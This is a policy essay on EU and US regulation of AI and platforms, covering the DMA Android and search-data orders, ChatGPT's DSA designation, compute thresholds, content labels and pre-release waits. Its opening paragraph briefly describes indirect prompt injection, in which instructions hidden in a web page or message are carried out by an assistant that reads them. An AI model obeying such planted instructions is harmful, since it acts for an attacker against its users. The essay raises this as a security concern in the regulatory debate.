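Google objects to the same terms for the opposite reason. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), the heads of Android security, warn of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and an assistant that reads them carries them out. The order leaves microphone, camera and screen data outside the certification scheme and requires Google to let users grant screen automation to uncertified apps. Twelve outside experts signed the post, though several work for testing or certification firms that could win business from such a scheme. Truth on the Market's *Europe's Privacy Paradox* points out that, in its two July orders, the Commission demands audits of anyone who receives anonymous search queries but relies on a user's consent before an app can reach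 messages and the microphone.

Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* argues that the companies use this language to shield their control of closed platforms. The risk could be real even if the companies benefit from citing it. But the figures Kleidermacher and Liderman give, such as $442 billion lost to scams in a year, cover fraud in general, so they do not show how much harm assistants with deep access would add.

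Users may not take up rival assistants. In the American experiment with search engines, giving people an easy choice moved hardly anyone away from Google, and phone makers remain free to decide which assistant is the default. But few people had wanted Bing, whereas Kleidermacher and Liderman themselves report that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Google's assistant may not be the one users prefer, in which case the order has a better chance of moving them to rivals than the removal of the Google Maps link had.

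The more likely failure is that Google holds features back. It must share new functions of the 11 features once its own services get them, so it could keep a function out of the EU, as Apple did with Siri AI. Google has a reason to limit this, because each month without a feature makes Gemini less attractive to users its rivals also want. Most functions will probably reach Europe, some of them months late, and rivals will probably gain use mainly among people who already have their apps.

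Three measurements would test that forecast. The first is the gap between the launch dates of new Gemini functions in the EU and in Britain. The second is the share of assistant requests on Android phones that go to rivals, before and after August 2027, in EU countries and in European countries outside the EU. The third, which bears on the security dispute, is the number of confirmed thefts and account takeovers through assistants per million users in both groups of countries. If certified and uncertified assistants have similar rates, Google's case for stricter limits on access is weak.

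### Sharing Google's search data

The second order requires Google to share data on what people search for, what it shows them and what they click. Google has sold such a dataset since March 2024. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also reports that Google released the data quarterly, and that they were on average four and a half months old when buyers received them. The search-data edition of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says Google removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, and reports no meaningful uptake of the dataset.

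Those missing queries matter because a small search engine has seen few examples of them. The new method filters by word instead of by whole query. Google must drop unusually long queries and those containing rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. It must also ensure that each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others. A search for "plumber open sunday morning old town" would have failed Google's test if fewer than 30 people had typed it, but it can pass the new one because every word in it is common.

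The effectiveness of the anonymisation is disputed. The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reported that a Google red team, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had re-identified users within two hours. That test used the April draft, and both Google and the Commission ran further tests before the final version. An independent team could settle the dispute by attacking a sample of the final dataset and publishing how many users it identified correctly. The Commission has promised a review every two years and can reopen the decision at any time.

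ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures* (2026), from an American think tank, warned that rivals would free-ride on Google's work and that search would improve more slowly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argued instead that sharing should lower the barrier created by Google's scale, since a search engine with more users learns more from them and so attracts even more users. The final terms address part of ITIF's objection. Recipients may not use the data to copy Google's results systematically or to train general-purpose AI models. The data are at least seven days old, and each recipient gets them for at most five years.

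The terms themselves could still limit entry. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. Read literally, these terms exclude a three-year-old firm that entered the EU last year. Recipients also face the fixed cost of independent audits, which they must pass before they get any data, again within six months, and every year after that.

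The price of Google's data depends on how many firms join. Google may recover only the extra cost of sharing plus a limited return on capital, and it divides the initial common cost among the firms in the process when access opens. If that cost were €10 million, 20 firms would each pay €500,000 towards it, while four would each pay €2.5 million. A high price could therefore deter firms whose joining would lower it. Cost-based pricing is still far better for entrants than Google's earlier approach of basing the price on the data's value.

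In the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's market share unchanged. This suggests that data sharing will have little effect on the market shares of ordinary search engines in Europe. Its effect on AI chatbots that search the web is still an open question. The Commission made them eligible for the data, they already have users, and they need good search results to keep their answers accurate. A recipient could measure the benefit by building two versions of its search system, one with Google's data and one without, and showing them to randomly chosen users. If the version with the data does no better after a year, the order has not lowered the barrier it targeted.

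Google must begin sharing search data in January 2027, but its court challenge may change that. It announced on 29 September that it had appealed against both orders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google argues that Android is already open and that the data rules lack adequate safeguards and users' consent, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the search-data order in the meantime. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

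### Should generative AI have its own category?

Both orders rest on services that the DMA already covers, a search engine and an operating system. A standalone chatbot can escape the law whatever its size, as ICLE, an American research centre, has pointed out. According to the European Commission, many respondents to its consultation asked for changes to the law to deal with AI, and some of them wanted a new category for generative AI. Many others preferred strict enforcement of the existing rules. In its April 2026 review, the Commission sided with the second group. It left generative AI off the list of covered services "at this time", as Kirkwood reports. The Commission will instead act where a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, or where an assistant fits an existing category such as virtual assistants, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of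 the Digital Markets Act*.

The case against a new category comes from a study by the law professor Thibault Schrepel, which Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, summarises for CCIA Europe. The trade association commissioned the study, and its members include several gatekeepers. Schrepel argues that the law and the technology do not fit together in three respects:

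- The DMA assumes that data stay within one service, but an AI system uses them in training, in later adjustment, while answering and in its memory of past chats.
- It assumes fixed points of access, but an AI agent decides what to connect to as it works.
- Its ban on self-preferencing covers the ranking of existing items, but a generative system writes something new.

The third objection is the most serious for a regulator. A chatbot that recommends one hotel in a paragraph of text hasn't ranked anything, but it steers the guest more firmly than a list would. A regulator could still ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times and count which firms it names. The Android order suggests a way around the second objection, since it requires equal results for rivals without prescribing the technical method. Schrepel would rely on ordinary competition law, case by case. The WhatsApp case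 supports that view, because the Commission issued an interim order within eight months of Meta's announcement even though the DMA had no matching duty.

Search is the standard counterexample. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, recalls that European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google over search, largely without success. She fears that Google could come to dominate AI services much faster. Google learns from its users' interactions, can finance losses for longer than new firms, and controls the phone through which most people reach an assistant. In this account, competition looks healthy until rivals lose access to users and stop improving.

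The Commission's next review is due in 2029. The DMA took 39 months to go from proposal to binding duties, so a new category that followed the review at the same pace would bind its first companies in 2032. The Commission can open a market investigation sooner, as it has for cloud computing. A category added early may fit badly, but waiting may mean that the rules arrive after the market has settled.

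Two figures would indicate which danger is closer: the share of people who use more than one assistant in a month, and how far usage shifts when a rival releases a clearly better model. While both stay high, waiting to regulate does little harm. If users stop responding to better models, the market is probably tipping, and judging by the search cases, ordinary competition law would then act too late.

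### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT already falls under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and risks to the public. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users there. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses, including to elections, public health and minors, take steps to reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

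The duties apply to search, but in many conversations ChatGPT answers from its training without searching the web. This gives OpenAI an incentive to have the model search less, especially on sensitive subjects, and to argue that answers without a search fall outside the law. Because OpenAI decides when ChatGPT searches, it also influences how many search users it has. Answers without a search are more likely to be out of date and show no sources to check. If OpenAI did this often, a law meant to improve public information would have made it less reliable.

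This is possible but unlikely. To fall below the line, OpenAI would have to lose 72% of its search users in the EU. A smaller drop would save little, because the cost of audits and assessments hardly changes with the number of searches. Users also want current answers, and a chatbot that stopped searching would lose them to one that still searched. Cutting back on search may not free OpenAI from these duties in any case. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They add that designating ChatGPT as a gatekeeper under the DMA's existing search category no longer looks far-fetched, which would close part of the classification gap without a new category.

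Being classed as a search engine also benefits a chatbot, because it entitles the chatbot to Google's search data. If OpenAI's search service reached gatekeeper size, though, Google could add a profit margin to the price of that data.

Researchers can check for the incentive directly by asking ChatGPT the same questions about elections, medicines and current events from EU countries and comparable non-EU countries, before and after January 2027, and recording how often it searches the web. The forecast is that they will find no measurable difference.

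### Lines that firms can stay below

The EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both spare smaller developers, but they measure size differently. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. To see how much that is, take 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity:

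10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Each measure misses some capable models. Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the requirement falls by two thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026 and fall below the threshold. A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each question. Revenue avoids this problem, but a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet could train the most capable model in the world and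 stay below $500 million.

*Bunching* happens when firms hold themselves just under a line to avoid what lies above it. Suppose a firm earns a profit margin m on each extra dollar of revenue and crossing the line L costs it F a year. It does better by staying at the line if its revenue R would otherwise be

R < L + F / m

With a cost of $5 million and a margin of 20%, only firms that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $525 million have a reason to hold back. Few AI developers will be in that range in any year, and most of those will be growing fast. The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations can stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵ and lose almost nothing, because ability rises slowly with computing power. The leading laboratories train far above the threshold and would not cut back to avoid it. The law also weakens the incentive to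 stay below the threshold, because the Commission can designate a model that falls short of it if the model's abilities justify doing so.

Firms respond to thresholds of this kind. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. They found that unusually many firms had 49. Their main estimate put the cost of these rules at 3.4% of national income.

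Meta removed business users from Facebook's Marketplace and asked the Commission to take the service off its list under the DMA. The Commission agreed in April 2025, after finding that Marketplace's yearly business users in 2024 were below the 10,000 at which the law presumes that a service is a gateway for businesses. The law was meant to protect businesses that depend on a gatekeeper, but it had the opposite effect on those Meta removed. There seems to be no study of whether AI developers bunch below either compute threshold. Such a study would need developers' own records of training runs, because outside estimates of computing power are too rough to distinguish a run at 0.99 times a threshold from one at 1.05 times.

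Thresholds are still worth having because they spare small firms the fixed costs that weigh most on them. Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gained most from the French rules because they avoided a cost that their larger competitors paid. Some bunching is therefore likely just under the EU's computing threshold and almost none under New York's revenue threshold, and the benefit to small developers should outweigh both. The bigger risk is that capable models fall below a fixed computing threshold as methods improve. Regulators can track this by testing a sample of models from just below the threshold each year and comparing them with the weakest models above it.

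### Labels and the content without them

The EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The labels show how content was made, so a real photograph with a false caption gets none. Fakes from people who ignore the law also go unlabeled. If people come to expect labels, they may assume that an unlabeled image is genuine.

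Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of labeling AI-made images in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a preregistered survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. As intended, labels made false claims accompanied by AI-made images less believable, but they also made true claims with such images less believable. When labels were in use, people also found false claims with human-made images more credible.

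Whether labels help overall depends on the mix. Let a be the share of false posts that carry a label, d the fall in belief in those posts and u the rise in belief in the others. Labels reduce false belief only if

a × d > (1 − a) × u

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10 percentage points and u is 2. Labels then help if more than one in six false posts has one. Average belief in false posts falls by 4 points if half are labeled, but rises by 1.4 points if only one in twenty is. Better enforcement can therefore determine whether the rule works or backfires.

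Labels may also have very little effect in either direction. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. The study measured persuasion by text, so it leaves open how labels affect belief in unlabelled images.

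Both studies measured reactions in a survey, where people look at each item more carefully than in a feed. A platform could run a better test by showing labels to a random half of its users and asking both halves about unlabelled posts. It would have to randomise by user, because the effect being tested comes from seeing labels on other posts. Labelling would probably bring a small benefit for each labelled fake and a smaller harm for each of a much larger number of unlabelled ones, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

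### Waiting before a model is released or put to work

No country in the earlier cases required a platform to get permission before launching a product. In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares it with two other major proposals in Congress, and none of the three is law. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed other measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under one of them, a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

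The two proposals cover different risks. Requiring approval before release would still let a developer use the model internally, so a firm facing a slow review could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Similar permitted substitutes weakened earlier rules, but this one matters more because a dangerous model can do harm inside a laboratory. Amodei's wait applies to internal use but would not stop a release.

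Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading firms want rules that keep others out. That charge fits a review that every developer must pass, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. It fits the wait less well, since only a developer with a much stronger model has to wait, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. But if the leaders all wait together, none loses ground to another, so the delay may benefit them.

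Work could also move abroad to avoid a rule on internal use. A release rule is harder to avoid this way, because a laboratory that moves still needs approval to sell in the United States, just as Booking.com must follow the DMA wherever it has its offices. Foreign competitors that face no such rule would gain as well. A leader that is eight months ahead and waits 75 days twice a year, without using the time for anything else, would lose about five months a year and its whole lead in about 19 months. A wait adopted by one country would probably last only while its laboratories had a comfortable lead or other countries adopted it too.

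Against these costs stands the chance of releasing a dangerous model. Let p be the chance that a given model would cause a disaster, q the chance that a review catches it, H the harm and D the cost of the delay. A review is worth having if

p × q × H > D

If the delay costs $5 billion, a review catches half of all dangerous models and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the review pays for itself when the probability of a disaster without review (p) is above 1%. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, p must be above 10%. People who disagree about these rules mostly disagree about p and the cost of a disaster (H), and data on hotel prices and search traffic don't help estimate either.

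Drug approval is a closer comparison for AI models than platform regulation is. When a manufacturer applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, which restarted the clock, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. Her review spared the country a disaster, but 60 days would not have been enough if she had been unable to extend them. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and Sam Peltzman later estimated that the new requirements had sharply cut the number of new drugs, a loss that few patients could see. The warning about thalidomide came from countries that had already approved it, and its use there did not endanger Americans, whereas a dangerous AI model that is freely available in one country may harm people in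 all of them.

The analogy with platform rules fails for an approval rule meant to prevent AI disasters. Researchers could measure the effects of the French ban on parity clauses because many hotels in many countries took bookings every day, and France could have repealed the law if it had raised prices. If a review prevents a disaster, an ordinary retrospective evaluation would count the delay but miss the main benefit, because the disaster never appears in the data. A disaster that the review fails to prevent may be irreversible. Hirschman hoped that governments would correct their mistakes as they went, but that requires the first mistake to be survivable and not too damaging. The evidence on platforms can still help predict how firms will respond to an approval rule, such as by keeping models in-house, but it can't show whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

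Some of a review's effects can be measured before any disaster, because laboratories know when they finished each past model and when they or others found its serious flaws. If 30 of 40 serious flaws were found within 60 days of finishing the models, a 60-day wait would have exposed those 30 before wider use. If most flaws surfaced only after millions of people had used a model, a wait would mainly delay release, and expanding access gradually would catch more flaws.
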